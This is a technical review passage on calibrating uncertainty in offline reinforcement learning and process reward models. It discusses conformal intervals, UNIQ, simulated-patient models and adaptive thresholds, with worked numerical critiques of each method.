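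Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, construct such intervals for tasks that never end. Recorded trajectories are finite, so they never contain a complete return. Gan and colleagues therefore combine k observed rewards with G′, a random draw from a learned distribution of the return from the state reached after k steps:

G̃ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏG′

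The calibration error is the distance between G̃ and the estimated value.

These errors aren't exchangeable with the error in a new starting state, because consecutive states in a trajectory depend on each other, later states differ from starting states, and the data may come from another policy. To reduce these problems, Gan and colleagues calibrate on random subsamples that favour cases resembling the new situation. A case's weight depends on how much more common its state is among starting states than in the calibration data. For each of the k steps, they also multiply the weight by the probability of the recorded action under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one.

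They prove that with enough calibration data, the coverage falls short of its target by at most

½E|ŵ − w| + √(2LγᵏW)

The first term is half the average error in the weights. In the second, L is the highest probability density of any return, and W measures how far the learned distribution of returns is from the true one. Suppose the weights are perfect, returns are normally distributed with standard deviation 2, W is 0.1 and γ is 0.8. The theorem then guarantees coverage of only 72% for k = 1 and 79% for k = 5.

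The actual coverage was much better. In two artificial tasks, it stayed close to the 90% target for every k from 1 to 5, with and without a change of policy, while intervals taken directly from the learned distribution were too narrow. However, the policy changes were small. In one task, the probability of moving from the first state to the second rose from 0.4 to 0.5. If a new policy always took an action that the old one took a tenth of the time, a five-step case that matched the new policy would have a weight of 100,000, and a few such cases would determine the interval.

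The discount factor of 0.8 also made the tasks easier. At that discount factor, five observed rewards carry 67% of the weight in the return. With γ = 0.99 they would carry only 5%, so the calibration would mostly compare the model's predictions with draws from the same model.

### Using calibration to set the degree of caution

UNIQ, the method that Upadhyay introduced in June 2026, uses a conformal quantile to decide how cautious an offline agent should be in each state. It builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values only from actions that occur in the data. In IQL, a parameter τ determines where a state's value lies between the average value of those actions (τ = 0.5) and the highest (τ close to 1). IQL uses the same τ everywhere, while UNIQ lowers it where the critics disagree:

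1. It holds out a fifth of the recorded transitions.
2. For each one, it calculates the gap |r + γV̄(s′) − V̄(s)|, where V̄ is the ensemble's average value.
3. It takes a high quantile q of these gaps.
4. It divides the ensemble spread in each state by q. The larger the ratio, the lower the τ.

UNIQ can also subtract a multiple of the spread from its training targets. On nine simulated walking and running tasks, it averaged 85.2 over three seeds, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for a method with a much larger ensemble. In a single-seed test on four of the tasks, leaving out the division by q reduced the average score from 59.4 to 45.2. But about three quarters of this drop came from one task, where a single run is weak evidence because the full method scored 59.3 in this test and 101.6 in the main results.

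The gaps in step 2 also contain no observed returns. The state that always leads back to itself, with a known reward of 2 and γ = 0.9, has a value of 20. If the critics' average is 50, the error is 30 but the gap is only |2 + 45 − 50| = 3. Random rewards, however, cause large gaps even where the values are exactly right.

Upadhyay correctly describes q as a scale factor "rather than a per-state conformal guarantee". The paper's further claim that the spread should rarely exceed q in states like those in the data doesn't follow. If critics in the self-returning state have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, the gap is zero but the spread is 10. UNIQ's scores therefore support dividing by q as a way to make one setting work across tasks with different reward scales, not as a way to correct the uncertainty against measured error.

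### Training on simulated patients

Another approach is to train a model on simulated cases, where the designer can generate outcomes under any policy. *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* does this for medical treatment policies. The researchers simulate many patient populations, each with its own random rules for how patients respond. For each population, they generate a set of recorded histories and then the outcomes under a different policy. The network learns to predict the distribution of these outcomes and can then be applied to a new dataset without further training.

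The researchers measured coverage in settings that combined real patient records with simulated treatments and outcomes. The model's 95% intervals contained the true average outcome about 90% of the time, for horizons from 2 to 10 steps. A competing network that used dropout was severely overconfident, and in one setting its intervals became narrower as the horizon grew. Coverage deviated most from 95% in tasks where no recorded patient had followed the policy being evaluated. When at least some patients had followed it, coverage was generally above 90%.

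The model probably understates its uncertainty about the average outcome, because its 95% intervals contain that average only 90% of the time. They should contain it more than 95% of the time, since the model trained on single outcomes and its intervals also include the randomness of those outcomes. If this randomness and the uncertainty about the average had equal variances, for example, a correct 95% interval for a normally distributed outcome would contain the average 99% of the time.

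### Process reward models

When a language model solves a mathematical problem step by step, each partial solution is a state and the model is the policy. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no discounting, the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will complete it correctly. Many process reward models, networks that score partial solutions, estimate this probability. (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the term for models that judge whether each step is correct.) Rollouts are easy here because the language model can continue from any step as often as needed.

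Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, generated eight solutions to each of 500 problems and continued each solution eight times from every step. They found that even leading reward models often overestimated the chance of success, especially for weak language models and hard problems. One reason is that the chance depends on which language model continues the solution, information the reward model doesn't have. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) accordingly separates uncertainty in the reward model from uncertainty due to the policy.

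Standard corrections apply the same function to every score, so they have the same weakness as a single scale factor. Park and colleagues found that these corrections often helped with weak language models, whose success the reward model consistently overestimated, but typically failed on AIME, a harder competition. The researchers instead retrained the reward model to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability from the problem and the steps so far.

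*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) uses optimal transport, a technique for mapping one distribution onto another, to learn all the quantiles at once. The table shows calibration errors for one language model paired with one reward model. Each error is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates across groups of cases with similar predictions.

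| Correction | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression (Park and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Quantile regression (Ma and colleagues) | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Optimal transport (Ma and colleagues) | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

Both groups calibrated on problems from the MATH collection, so AIME tests whether the correction transfers to harder problems. Their results differ sharply but aren't directly comparable. The uncorrected errors also differ, and Ma and colleagues trained only a new output layer for their version of quantile regression, while Park and colleagues also adjusted the network itself. Still, a remaining error of 0.42 shows that a correction can work well on familiar problems and leave large errors on new ones.

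The scale of these estimates matters when an agent uses them to decide how many solutions to generate. To get at least one correct solution with probability C, it needs about log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) attempts, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. For C = 0.99, this is 7 attempts if p = 0.5 and 44 if p = 0.1. An agent that estimates p as 0.5 when it is 0.1 stops after 7 attempts and has a 52% chance of a correct solution.

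Park and colleagues tested this use on MATH-500. With 64 attempts per problem, one language model reached 64.4% accuracy. When uncorrected scores set the number of attempts, the model made about one per problem and its accuracy fell to 46.7%. When the corrected 10% quantile set the number, the model made 36% of the original number of attempts and reached 62.2% accuracy.

The predicted quantiles show how much success rates vary among partial solutions that look alike to the reward model. This can reveal errors that a posterior variance misses. In the earlier example of two states that looked identical, the agent was confident that both were worth 5, but their true values were 0 and 10. Several rollouts from each state would reveal both values, and a network trained on those values would learn quantiles close to 0 and 10.

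However, eight continuations give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If the true probability is exactly 0.5, two or fewer succeed in 14% of cases, so the 10% quantile of the observed rates is 0.25 even when the value is known exactly. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) predicts a Beta distribution for the success probability and trains it to make the observed count likely, for example four successes in eight continuations. The likelihood of the count already accounts for the randomness of the eight continuations, so this randomness doesn't have to widen the Beta distribution.

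### When the agent acts on the corrected uncertainty

Intervals with correct coverage on average may not have it for the decisions an agent takes itself. Suppose the agent in the first table acts alone in the half of cases with the narrowest intervals and hands the rest to a human. After rescaling, it acts in the noisy states, where coverage is 80%, and defers in the rarely visited ones, where coverage is nearly 100%. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true value are therefore for decisions the agent takes alone.

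Separate factors for the two groups, 4 for the noisy states and 1 for the others, would solve this problem. But the designer has to know which groups matter, and each group needs its own rollouts. At 3,200 per group, twenty groups would need 64,000. Even then, the coverage is only an average within each group.

Changing the agent's policy changes the true values and the states it visits, so the designer has to repeat the rollouts. UNIQ recalculates q periodically during training, but Upadhyay notes that the coverage guarantee holds only at the time of calibration. Upadhyay suggests extending UNIQ with a 2021 method by Gibbs and Candès that adjusts the threshold after every case. For 90% coverage and a step size η, the threshold rises by 0.9η when an interval misses and falls by 0.1η when it doesn't. These changes balance when one interval in ten misses, so the long-run coverage approaches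 90% even if the policy or the environment changes.

The method adjusts the intervals only after they have failed. If the errors double and the threshold has to rise from 3.3 to 6.6, the rise takes at least 37 misses at a step size of 0.1. An agent in deployment also usually observes only one return per decision, so the method can correct the agent's intervals for returns but not its uncertainty about values.
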